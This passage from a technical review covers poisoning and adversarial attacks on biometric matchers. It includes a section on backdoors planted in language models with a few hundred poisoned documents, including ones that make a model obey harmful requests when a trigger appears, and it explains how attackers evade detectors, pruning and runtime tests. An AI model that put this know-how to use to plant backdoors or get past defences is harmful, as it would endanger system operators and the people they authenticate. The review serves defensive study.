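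A linear score shows why this is possible. Suppose that one corner pixel is 0 in every ordinary image and that the other pixels produce scores between −5 and 5. Giving the corner pixel a weight of 12 changes no ordinary score, because the weight is multiplied by zero. If the attacker sets that pixel to 1, every score becomes positive. Training on ordinary images never corrects this weight, because the gradient with respect to it is zero. In a real network the trigger overlaps with ordinary features, so the two are less cleanly separated.

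Gu and colleagues planted backdoors mainly by adding falsely labelled images containing a trigger to the training data. One network, trained to recognise US traffic signs, classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it bore the trigger, a yellow sticky note. The network's accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 1%. After they retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. Retraining a downloaded network for a new task therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor.

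The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process. Someone who can only slip a few images into the data has a harder task.

### Five photographs among 600,000

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested that weaker attacker on face recognition. The attacker knew neither the network nor its training data and could only add images labelled as the person to be impersonated. Chen and colleagues trained a network called DeepID from scratch on a data set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

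The triggers included a single photograph of another person with random noise of up to 5 grey levels, patterns blended into the whole image, and glasses drawn onto the face. The attacker could make a pattern faint in the training images, to hide it from reviewers, and stronger when using the backdoor. Without poisoned data, the network's accuracy was 97.83%.

| Trigger | Strength in training / in use | Poisoned images | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
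|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | Whole image | 5 | 100% | 97.50–97.85% |
| Cartoon pattern | 2% / 20% | 115 | 83.0% | 97.26% |
| Cartoon pattern | 2% / 20% | 577 | 99.9% | 97.13% |
| Random pattern | 20% / 50% | 115 | 97.4% | 97.82% |
| Medium sunglasses | Solid / solid | 57 | About 90% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 20% / solid | 57 | Over 90% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Large black-framed glasses | 20% / solid | 57 | 7.3% | 97.5–98.0% |
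| Medium black-framed glasses | 20% / solid | 115 | 22.1% | 97.5–98.0% |

With 577 poisoned images, every type of glasses worked more than 90% of the time. The wrong photograph, pattern or glasses never activated the backdoor. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they covered more of the area around the eyes.

The 100% result applies only to noisy copies of the same photograph, so the network had to memorise one picture rather than recognise the attacker in a new one. The poisoned images were also a larger share of the target's images than the size of the whole data set suggests. The average person had about 470 images, so 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of an average target's images.

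Chen and colleagues tested the attack physically by photographing five people at five angles in real sunglasses and reading glasses. They tested each person on a network trained without that person's photographs, using photographs of the other four as part of the poison. When wearing the sunglasses, two people fooled the network at every angle once the training data contained 40 poisoned images, but the other three still failed at some angles after 200. When wearing the reading glasses, all five fooled it at one or more angles after 80. The sample was small, but the glasses were ordinary and several people could use the same pair.

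Simple checks did not stop the attacks. Counting each person's images did not expose the poison because the counts already varied in the clean data. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the overall average removed none of the poison from the two attacks tested. Chen and colleagues also tried a 37-layer network pretrained on clean faces, retraining only the last layer on poisoned data. This raised the number of images needed for the cartoon pattern to 1,154, but the random pattern now needed only 11 for a success rate of 99.9%.

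*Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that successful attacks on face recognition had been tested with the same trigger in training and use, and that the practical danger depends on how much a trigger can vary and still work. Chen's physical test is a partial exception, and its uneven results support the view that this variation matters.

### Backdoors in complete face systems

DeepID classified each face as one of a fixed list of people, whereas a modern matcher compares embeddings of people who were not in its training data. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* stresses that these modern systems work fundamentally differently from the classifiers in earlier backdoor research. Modern systems also run other networks before the matcher.

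Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, built 20 such systems, each with a face detector, a liveness check and an embedding network. They planted a backdoor in one component at a time, giving 15 attack cases. In the successful attacks, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and other people who wear it can then pass as the insider.

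An attack's survival rate was the share of triggered faces that the detector found, multiplied by the share that passed the liveness check and the share of triggered pairs of different people that the matcher accepted. For a detector triggered by a striped pattern, this was 0.989 × 0.767 × 0.986, or 74.8%. The table gives the best averages over the 20 systems.

| Component with the backdoor | Stripes over the whole face | Best small patch |
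|---|---|---|
| Face detector | 74.8% | 19.4% |
| Liveness check | 61.0% | 36.5% |
| Embedding network | 64.1% | 21.7% |

Le Roux and colleagues say that the stripes are hardly possible to produce in real life, so the right-hand column is the better guide to physical attacks. The liveness check accounted for most of the difference. With a backdoored embedding network, the best patches made the matcher accept over 98% of pairs, but only about a fifth of the patched faces passed the liveness check, so testing the embedding network alone would have greatly overestimated the attack's success.

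A backdoor in the detector was the most effective in 16 of the 20 systems. It can make the detector report a face where there is only a trigger, or shift the estimated positions of the eyes and mouth so that the alignment step rotates the face. The distorted images then reach an unaltered embedding network, which gives them similar embeddings. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on another component, the liveness check, that lets fake faces through, and notes that little research exists on this threat.

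Several results suggest that the danger is limited. Le Roux and colleagues could not reliably create a master face, a trigger that matches people who enrolled normally. Their best average success rate was 15.2%, so the attacker still needs an insider. In a physical test with ten people and a beige sticky note, up to 70% of pairs matched when the photographs were taken on the same day, but only about 20% matched across different days. The systems also used a loose threshold. Without a backdoor, they accepted about 5% of ordinary pairs of different people, far above the 0.01% maximum that NIST proposed for biometric login. A stricter threshold might stop some of these attacks.

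*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that outsiders usually cannot poison the training data, because they don't know which system they face. It proposes enrolling with a specially computed pattern, which requires no poisoning. In Le Roux's tests, that attack survived 24.3% of the time, slightly more than the best patch on a backdoored embedding network. Poisoning the embedding network therefore gained a physical attacker little. Poisoning is a more realistic threat to a company that buys its data or networks from suppliers.

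### Searching for the trigger and its traces

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the trained network, in the training data, or in each new input. Every method relies on an assumption about how backdoors behave.

*Trigger reconstruction* requires the network and some clean images. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to each class. If most classes need a patch of about 100 pixels and one needs only 9, that class probably has a backdoor. The method relies on the trigger being small and working on almost any image. A pattern spread over the whole face may not stand out this way, and an embedding network has no fixed list of classes to search. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) develops a search for wearable triggers, but tests it on the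 same data set and type of classifier that Chen and colleagues used.

*Statistical traces* help a defender who has the training data. Activation clustering divides the images of each class into two groups according to the network's internal activations, and treats an unusually small group as suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Both assume that poisoned images produce different activations from honest images with the same label. *RPP* (2026) tested this on several attacks:

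| Attack | How it works | Spectral signatures, caught / false alarms | Activation clustering, caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch, false labels | 93.1% / 5.6% | 97.8% / 2.8% |
| Blend | Pattern over the whole image, false labels | 91.8% / 4.9% | 96.4% / 5.7% |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 59.6% / 8.8% | 23.1% / 10.6% |
| Sleeper Agent | Hidden trigger, correct labels | 61.3% / 5.1% | 45.6% / 17.9% |
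| Narcissus | Computed trigger, correct labels | 12.1% / 8.5% | 9.3% / 26.7% |

Both methods work well on the attacks from 2017. On Narcissus, activation clustering flagged clean images almost three times as often as poisoned ones, so it would mostly discard good data. A newer detector, ASSET, caught 92.1% of the Narcissus images but only 52.9% of those from Sleeper Agent. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot rely on any one of these detectors. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that spectral signatures struggle with subtle backdoors, and describes face-recognition triggers as ordinary as makeup and hats.

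*Pruning with retraining* is meant to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the units that respond least and retrains the rest on clean data. This assumes that the backdoor uses units that are inactive on ordinary images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed the method in 2018 as Fine-Pruning and reported that in some cases it cut the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on clean data by only 0.4%.

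*Runtime tests* examine each input as it arrives. STRIP, by Gao and colleagues (2019), blends the input with several clean images and compares the network's predictions. The predictions should vary for a face without a trigger, whereas a face with a strong trigger should still be identified as the target. The test assumes that the trigger survives blending and works on any face.

Le Roux and colleagues proposed a defence for embedding networks based on how quickly the network learns each identity. Their networks learned the poisoned identity faster than clean ones, so the researchers removed the fastest-learned identity every 500 batches, ten in all. In their tests, the backdoor was gone by batch 3,000. The method requires training from scratch, and they did not test it against an attacker who makes the poisoned identity harder to learn.

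### Attacks designed around the defences

Attackers have found ways around each of the four main approaches. The Fine-Pruning study describes an attacker who prunes the idle units first, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and then puts the idle units back. A defender who only prunes will delete the wrong units, so the method also includes retraining, which weakened that backdoor too.

Tan and Shokri (2019) trained a network with a penalty for any difference between its internal activations on clean and triggered inputs. This removed the traces that statistical detectors rely on. The attacker must control training, so the method suits a dishonest model supplier but not someone who can only add images to the training data.

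Qi and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that needs only poisoned data. They gave some images containing the trigger their true labels, so the trigger alone no longer separated poisoned images from clean ones, and reported that this evaded detectors based on activations. However, in *RPP*'s test, activation clustering caught 91.7% of the images from the patch version of this attack, and spectral signatures caught 85.9%. The attack's success at evading detection evidently depends on details of the training set-up.

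WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran designed in 2021, warps images instead of adding a fixed patch. They reported that it evaded Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning and STRIP. An attacker can also violate STRIP's assumption that a trigger still works after the input is blended with other images. If the trigger works only on certain people's faces, blending in someone else's face disrupts the trigger.

### What a training certificate proves

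For small amounts of poison, a certificate could end the contest between attackers and defenders by proving that the poison cannot change a network's answer. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for each weight, a range containing every value it could take under any poisoning within a set limit. It updates these ranges at each training step, then checks whether any network within the final ranges could give a different answer.

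A batch of four examples might give one weight gradients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.35. Training clips each gradient to between −0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker can replace one example with anything. Replacing 0.5 with −0.5 gives the lowest possible average, 0.1, and replacing 0.2 with 0.5 gives the highest, 0.425. If the weight starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the weight ends the step between 0.9575 and 0.99. The calculation for the next step must cover every starting value in that range, so the ranges tend to widen as training continues.

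The calculation typically adds less time than one ordinary training run takes. But it treats each weight separately, as if the attacker could poison different examples for each one, which makes the ranges too wide. In a test with a ten-weight SVM and one flipped label, the calculation took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact method reduced this width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

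The networks were small. One predicted household electricity use with a single hidden layer of 50 units. In a test on medical images, only the last layer learned from potentially poisoned data. A test on handwritten digits first reduced each image to 32 numbers. There, voting over disjoint training sets certified more digits than the method being tested at every level of poisoning, but it used 3,000 networks and took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds. A certificate against backdoors must also assume a limit on how much the trigger can change an input at test time.

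The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues used on a small SVM in February 2026 removes the excess width. Its equations also cover networks with rectified units, but the experiments all used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. A network would be much harder to certify, because each unit needs an on-or-off variable for every example in every training step. Two layers of 50 units, trained for 16 steps on batches of 20, would need 32,000 such variables. Nobody has yet shown that the method can certify even a small network exactly, and a face network has millions of weights.

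Like the exact method, Abstract Gradient Training certifies only one training run, so an owner who retrains with a new random seed needs a new certificate.

### Does the share of poison matter, or the number?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of poisoned documents needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Researchers usually report poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggests instead that a larger data set is safer. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the standard runs. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

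The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-weight model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

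The corner-pixel example suggests that this is because clean data without the trigger do little to counteract what the network learns from the poisoned samples. In an attack on general accuracy, however, the clean data directly counteract the poison. The certified limit for SVMs grows with the share of poison, and Sosnin and colleagues found that larger batches gave tighter guarantees for networks because they diluted a fixed number of poisoned samples.

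It is less clear that a constant number of poisoned images is enough in face recognition. Chen's results with five and 57 images are consistent with it, but the study used one data set and never varied the amount of clean data. Le Roux and colleagues found that their backdoors still worked with 0.05% of the images poisoned, but collapsed below that, at less than one poisoned image per batch. Their test cannot show whether the share or the number matters, because lowering the share of a fixed data set also lowers the number. Settling the question would take a test that keeps the poisoned images fixed while adding more people and clean photographs.

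The share of poisoned images within one identity may matter more than their share of the whole data set, since the poison has to attach a trigger to that identity. Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many identities and capping the number of images of each. The cap limits how many poisoned images an attacker can add under one name, however large the data set is.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. In a separate test, they used a backdoor that switched the model's language. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been spread through training.

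## What do crafted inputs do to a biometric matcher?

An attacker who cannot poison a matcher's training data can still craft inputs for the trained network. The methods are largely the same as those used against image classifiers, but a matcher compares embeddings, so the attacker has to move an embedding instead of changing the predicted class. In *impersonation*, they move it towards a victim's template so that the system accepts them as the victim. In *concealment*, also called obfuscation, they move it away from their own template so that the system fails to recognise them, for example when it searches a watchlist.

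### Towards a victim or away from oneself

Let f(x) be the embedding of the attacker's photograph, scaled to length 1. Let a be the attacker's own template, v the victim's template and δ the change to the photograph. Within the perturbation budget, the attacker tries to

- minimise f(x + δ)·a for concealment, or
- maximise f(x + δ)·v for impersonation.

Attackers rarely have the templates, so they use the embeddings of ordinary photographs. Gradient attacks on classifiers can then be adapted by changing only the loss function. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) adapted two of these attacks, using a loss based on the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original photographs. In its example, a single gradient-sign step lowered the similarity between the two photographs to 0.27, below the threshold of 0.36. Projected gradient descent (PGD) lowered it to 0.12 but left more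 visible traces.

Impersonation is usually harder than concealment because the embedding has to move in one particular direction, whereas almost any large movement will conceal the attacker. Suppose the threshold is 0.36, and the attacker's photograph scores 0.70 against their own template and 0.05 against the victim's. Turning the embedding by 60° in a direction at right angles to both templates halves both scores. The first falls to 0.35, so the system no longer recognises the attacker. The second falls to 0.025, so the attacker is slightly further from passing as the victim.

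The threshold also affects the two goals in opposite ways. An operator who raises it makes impersonation harder and concealment easier.

### A network that alters faces

PGD computes a new change for every photograph. Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, trained a network to produce the change in a single pass. Their generator takes a photograph and outputs a faint mask, which the attacker adds to it. The training loss is

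realism loss + 10 × identity loss + size penalty

The realism loss comes from a second network that learns to tell altered photographs from real ones. The identity loss is the similarity to the original face for concealment, or 1 minus the similarity to the victim's face for impersonation. The size penalty grows only once the mask's Euclidean length exceeds a threshold, which was 3 for concealment and 8 for impersonation. The attacker needs only one photograph of the victim.

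Deb and colleagues trained the generator on about 494,000 photographs, using FaceNet as the only matcher. They tested it on 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), using five matchers with thresholds set for a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Matcher | Concealment, AdvFaces | Concealment, PGD | Impersonation, AdvFaces | Impersonation, PGD |
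|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used to compute the attacks) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 20.9% | 76.8% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 99.3% | 20.2% | 9.0% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 19.5% |
| Commercial matcher A | 83.0% | 18.7% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Commercial matcher B | 60.7% | 1.5% | 19.9% | 12.5% |

AdvFaces impersonated people much less often than it concealed them, even though the impersonation masks could be larger. But ordinary impostors pass only 0.1% of the time at these thresholds, so a success rate of 20% is about 200 times the normal rate. PGD's results suggest that the hard part of impersonation is transferring it to other matchers. Using FaceNet's gradients, PGD succeeded in 76.8% of comparisons with FaceNet, but in no more than 19.5% of those with any other matcher.

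The AdvFaces images were also closer to the originals. The concealment images had an average structural similarity of 0.95 for AdvFaces and 0.29 for PGD, where 1 means identical. AdvFaces mostly changed the eyebrows, eyes and nose, and took a hundredth of a second to alter each photograph.

AdvFaces was far more effective against ArcFace in a later study, *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020). On 484,514 pairs of photographs of the same person from LFW, at 0.1% FAR, the attack reduced ArcFace's genuine acceptance rate (GAR) from 99.82% to 0.17%. In the original study, the GAR after the attack would have been about 35%. The main reason is probably that the later attacks were designed to evade ArcFace, whereas the original generator had never used it. The later study also used a higher threshold, 0.36 instead of 0.28, which makes concealment easier. The 0.17% therefore applies to an attacker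 who can compute the attack on the target matcher, and the 35% to one who has to rely on a different network.

The type of change also mattered. In the same later test, ArcFace's GAR was 4.9% under PGD and 68.0% under an attack that warps the shape of the face.

All of these attacks are digital, so the attacker has to inject the altered image between the camera and the matcher or get it into the stored gallery. Deb and colleagues describe someone on a border agency's watchlist who enrols an altered photograph so that their real face later matches a harmless identity.

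### Glasses that carry the change

A physical attack must still work when photographed, and the attacker can only change what they wear. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif and colleagues (2016) changed only the frames of a pair of glasses, using a printed pattern computed from the network's gradients. Three people wore the frames and tried to pass as chosen targets on two networks. The networks identified about 16% to 100% of the photographs as the target, depending on the wearer and the target.

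The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had full access to the networks, which classified faces from short fixed lists of people instead of comparing embeddings. A short list makes impersonation easier because the target's score only has to exceed a few others. Deb and colleagues add that wearable attacks are unrealistic where a human operator is watching. An unattended phone may still have a liveness check, which can stop most patches that fool the embedding network, as the tests of complete face systems in the previous section showed.

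### Climbing the score

An attacker who knows nothing about the network can still raise their match score if the matcher returns it. They submit an image, make a small random change, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. If one change in ten helps, and each of those adds 0.002, going from 0.36 to a threshold of 0.50 takes 70 successful changes and about 700 queries.

An obvious countermeasure is to round the reported score so that small improvements don't show. If the system rounds to the nearest 0.05, a change that raises the true score from 0.372 to 0.377 is visible because it crosses the rounding point at 0.375, but most changes of that size don't affect the reported score. The attacker can get around this by adding random noise to the image and submitting it many times. If the noise shifts the score with a standard deviation of 0.01, the system reports 0.40 for about 38% of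 submissions before the change and 58% after it. A hundred submissions of each version are enough to tell them apart, so rounding slows the attack but doesn't prevent it.

A decision-based attack can work even when the matcher returns only an acceptance or rejection, the coarsest possible score, but it usually has to start from an image that already gets the desired answer. A picture of almost anyone else will do for concealment, but impersonation requires an image that the system already accepts as the victim, which most attackers don't have. Deb and colleagues report that an attack of this type by Dong and colleagues needed at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic face, and that most commercial matchers permit only a few queries at a time. Limiting attempts is therefore better protection than rounding scores, although it does not help if the attacker can buy a copy of the matcher and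 query that instead.

Score climbing is most dangerous when the attacker can submit embeddings directly to the matcher, on the channel from the feature extractor. If the score is the cosine similarity, an embedding with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere gets a score equal to the template's first number. An attacker could recover a 128-number template this way with 128 queries. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would change each number by at most 0.005, and the reconstructed embedding would still have a similarity above 0.998 to the real one. Even with one decimal place, the similarity would be about 0.95 if the template's numbers are normally distributed.

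An attacker can also reconstruct an image from a recovered template. Jain and colleagues report that numerous studies have done this with face, fingerprint and iris templates, and that some of the images matched the original person. Encrypting and authenticating this channel is therefore more important than coarsening the scores.

### Combining several photographs

Someone who has several photographs of a victim may be able to raise their score without any feedback. The embedding of each photograph reflects the victim's identity, but also the lighting, pose and expression of the moment. Averaging the embeddings keeps what they share and partly cancels the rest. If n photographs each score s against the template and c against one another, their average, scaled back to length 1, scores

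s · n / √(n + n(n − 1)c)

With three photographs, s = 0.50 and c = 0.45, the average scores 0.63. If the photographs are nearly the same, with c = 0.90, the average scores only 0.52. Three photographs from different occasions therefore help much more than three frames of one video.

This helps explain Russu's simulation, in which a face computed from three photographs outscored each of them. That attacker used knowledge of the matcher to search for the highest-scoring face, rather than averaging embeddings. An attacker who averages embeddings also needs some knowledge of the matcher, because they must compute an image that produces the average embedding. They could do this on the target network or on a surrogate, but an image computed on a surrogate may transfer poorly to the target.

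### Signatures: learned and hand-designed features

Handwritten signatures allow a fairly direct comparison of learned and hand-designed components. In *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019) gave every user a personal SVM, trained on five of that user's signatures and five from every other user. Some SVMs used features from the neural network SigNet, and others used 200 numbers that describe the image's texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. Because every matcher ends in an SVM, the study compares features and kernels rather than SVMs and neural networks themselves.

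The researchers used four collections of signatures from 350 people and attacked only images that every version had classified correctly. They tried to get genuine signatures rejected, and to get other people's ordinary signatures and deliberate imitations accepted. The table shows the success rate of the best attack in each case. A dash means the case does not apply, because the texture features involve no network to hide.

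| Goal | What the attacker lacks | Texture, linear SVM | Texture, Gaussian SVM | SigNet, linear SVM | SigNet, Gaussian SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected | Nothing | 80.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Training signatures | 43.9% | 82.5% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| | Training signatures and network | – | – | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Another person's signature accepted | Nothing | 46.0% | 0% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
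| | Training signatures | 28.7% | 0% | 46.6% | 74.7% |
| | Training signatures and network | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation accepted | Nothing | 46.2% | 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| | Training signatures | 26.0% | 0% | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| | Training signatures and network | – | – | 2.3% | 1.7% |

As with faces, it was easier to get a genuine signature rejected than to get another person's signature accepted. When the attacker had full knowledge, the strongest attack on the linear SVM with SigNet features needed an average change of 1.4 grey levels out of 255 for a rejection, but 6.1 for an acceptance. Hafemann and colleagues found that the noise in accepted forgeries was often visible.

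The Gaussian SVM on texture features accepted no false signatures under attack, but this may reflect weak attacks more than strong features. Texture features jump when a pixel becomes brighter than its neighbour, so they have no useful gradient, and the researchers could use only two gradient-free attacks with at most 1,000 steps each. The same two attacks got at most 3.5% of false signatures accepted by the SigNet systems, while a gradient attack succeeded on those systems at least 94.8% of the time. The texture systems were also much less accurate before any attack, with equal error rates of 20–28%, compared with 5–12% for SigNet.

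Keeping the network itself secret helped the defence. In the hardest case, the attacker had some of the victim's signatures but had to train their own copy of SigNet on different people, using the same design and training procedure. Almost no false signatures passed. In earlier work on object recognition, by contrast, attacks transferred well between networks trained on different examples of the same classes. The SigNet result fits the evidence that impersonation transfers poorly, but SigNet is small, and the AdvFaces masks still impersonated people on unfamiliar matchers about a fifth of the time.

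Hafemann and colleagues also tried two kinds of adversarial training, applied to the network but not to the SVMs. Training on PGD-style worst cases did not stop the strongest attack, which still got every genuine signature rejected, but the attacker had to make larger changes. With a linear SVM, the size of the change rose from 1.3 to 3.2 grey levels for getting a genuine signature rejected, and from 6.0 to 10.8 for getting another person's accepted. Since this attack searches for the smallest change that works, the size of the change is a better measure of the defence than the success rate.

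A simpler defence was to clean the image by turning faint marks back into blank background. On the linear SVM with ordinary SigNet features, the strongest attack's success rate in getting genuine signatures rejected fell from 100% to 18.4%. With the adversarially trained network, it fell only to 77.0%, probably because that network had forced the attacker to use darker marks, which survived the cleaning. The researchers do not regard cleaning as a robust defence, because an attacker who knows about it can use only marks dark enough to survive it.

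### How much of each matcher is learned

Most work has focused on face matchers because nearly all of them rely on deep networks. Matchers for other traits vary in how far learned features have replaced hand-designed ones.

| Trait | Hand-designed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Local texture patterns in older systems | Embeddings in nearly all current systems |
| Voice | Acoustic measurements and statistical models in older systems | Embeddings in modern systems |
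| Fingerprint | Minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, in most systems | Embeddings in some newer matchers |
| Iris | Binary codes in most systems | Under study |

The entries for fingerprints and irises come from Jain and colleagues, writing in 2021, so the share of matchers that are learned may have grown since. They warn against assuming that hand-designed matchers are safe. By 2021, researchers had already crafted successful attacks on iris matchers and turned a digital attack on a fingerprint liveness check into a physical one.

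Deb and colleagues compared a learned fingerprint matcher, DeepPrint, with two commercial ones. They added a module to their face generator that displaces minutiae in random directions and another that bends the whole print. The table shows the GAR of DeepPrint and one of the commercial matchers at 0.01% FAR, on 2,000 pairs of prints from a US government collection.

| Matcher | No attack | PGD | DeepFool (nearest boundary) | AdvBiom |
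|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 97.0% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 41.4% |
| DeepPrint | 94.6% | 68.8% | 30.4% | 46.4% |

Deb and colleagues conclude that the commercial matchers are more robust to attacks on individual pixels because DeepPrint relies heavily on texture. That may be true, but they computed the pixel attacks on DeepPrint, so the commercial matchers faced only attacks transferred from it. AdvBiom was trained without any of the three matchers and worked on all of them. It alters the features that identify a finger, a much larger change than a faint mask on a face. It is purely a concealment attack, and on one matcher it cut the average score for two prints of the same finger from 184 to 56, while the average for prints of different fingers moved by only 0.5.

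Voice matchers have changed much as face matchers have. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, describe the move from separate stages of hand-designed features and statistical models to networks that turn speech into an embedding. The system often compares embeddings by cosine similarity. An attacker can add an inaudible disturbance to a recording, then either send it as a file or play it aloud. Playing it aloud is harder because the disturbance has to survive the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone.

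Attackers can also start from a cloned voice, since current tools need very little recorded speech to make one. The clone may already score highly with the matcher, leaving only the detector of synthetic speech to get past. Kamel and colleagues describe attacks that add a small disturbance to the cloned voice to fool both the matcher and the detector. They also list large frauds, including one in which a bank in the United Arab Emirates lost about $35 million. The criminals in that case deceived people over the phone and by email, so it shows how convincing cloned voices are to people but is little evidence of how often they get past a matcher.

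### What defences cost and save

Deb and colleagues trained one FaceNet network normally and another adversarially, on one-step attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/256. Accuracy on unaltered faces from LFW was 99.13% with normal training and 98.27% with adversarial training. The difference is less than one percentage point, but the error rate roughly doubled, from 0.87% to 1.73%.

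The loss of accuracy is clearer at a realistic threshold. The same researchers tested ten defences of ArcFace at 0.1% FAR against six kinds of concealment attack, including AdvFaces, PGD and warping. The table shows the GAR for six of these defences.

| Defence | Type | Unaltered faces | Average under the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 34.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | Robust training | 96.4% | 11.2% |
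| Feature denoising | Robust training | 87.6% | 18.0% |
| MagNet | Purifier | 94.5% | 38.3% |
| Defense-GAN | Purifier | 96.8% | 39.2% |
| NRP | Purifier | 97.5% | 61.4% |
| FaceGuard | Detector and purifier | 99.8% | 77.5% |

With standard adversarial training, ArcFace rejected 3.6% of genuine pairs instead of 0.2%. It also did worse under attack than with no defence, which is surprising because adversarial training has worked well for object recognition. Deb and colleagues suggest that the training restricts the range of embeddings ArcFace can produce. Several of the six attacks, such as warping, also make changes that fall outside the perturbation limits usually used in training. The result suggests that a defence for classifiers may not work for a matcher, but a single set of training runs cannot show that adversarial training always fails on faces.

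A detector leaves the matcher unchanged, but it may only recognise the attacks it was trained on. When Deb and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on three gradient attacks, it classified more than 92% of images correctly in tests on those attacks. Its accuracy fell to 69% on AdvFaces and to 50%, no better than guessing, on the other two new attacks. A purifier can damage unaltered faces and cause the system to reject genuine users. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that limit this risk by purifying only the images a detector has flagged.

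During training, FaceGuard's generator keeps producing new and varied attacks on FaceNet, while its detector learns to spot them and its purifier learns to undo them. The detector was not trained on the six attacks in the LFW test, but it missed only 46 of 54,984 attacked images. It wrongly flagged 28 of 9,164 real ones. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every attack. These false alarms would do little harm, because the purified version of a real face usually still matches.

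The purifier was less successful than the detector. It raised the GAR under attack from 34.3% to 77.5%, so more than a fifth of attacked faces still failed to match their owners. Larger changes were easier to detect but harder to undo. When the detector flags an image from someone trying to hide from a search, the operator may do better to ask for a new photograph or call a human examiner than to rely on the purifier.

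These figures come from images designed to evade ArcFace, not to get past FaceGuard's detector or survive its purifier. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, have defeated most defences of this kind on object recognition, and FaceGuard's results do not rule out the same outcome on face recognition. The test also covered only concealment, whereas the operator of a banking app would worry more about impersonation.

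More recent papers describe the same gap. Kilany and Mahfouz write that networks trained against particular attacks are still vulnerable to others. For voice, Kamel and colleagues report that existing defences often fail when the attacker has no access to the model or plays the sound through the air, the conditions a deployed system is most likely to face.

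## Can an attacker poison a user's stored template or personal classifier?

Many matchers keep learning after enrolment, so an attacker who gets crafted samples accepted can change what the system stores about a user. In tests on face matchers, simulated attackers did this and later gained access with their own unaltered faces. Most of these attackers needed detailed knowledge of the matcher and several accepted samples, and none of the tests included a liveness check.

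### Why systems update their templates

Templates go out of date as people change. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) measured this with 2,476 frontal photographs taken under controlled conditions over nearly three years. Match scores between photographs of the same person fell as the time since enrolment grew, though only slightly for commercial matchers. *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025) cites similar evidence for fingerprints over several years. Typing rhythm changes sooner. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) reports measurable drift from the first weeks.

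One remedy is to re-enrol everyone from time to time. *Template self-update* saves users the trouble. If a new sample's score reaches the acceptance threshold, the system accepts the user. If the score also reaches an update threshold, which is often higher, the system adds the sample to the template.

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that deployed systems generally use the same threshold for accepting a sample and for updating the template, so that the template follows changes in the user's biometric. They say Apple's Face ID updates after a good-quality match, and also when the user enters the correct passcode soon after a rejection. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates, which would stop an attacker who has only a fake face.

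### How many samples does it take to move a template?

Suppose the template is the average of n enrolled samples, and the system updates it with any sample within a distance r. A higher update threshold means a smaller r. Each update moves the template by 1/n of its distance to the new sample:

new template = old template + (sample − old template)/n

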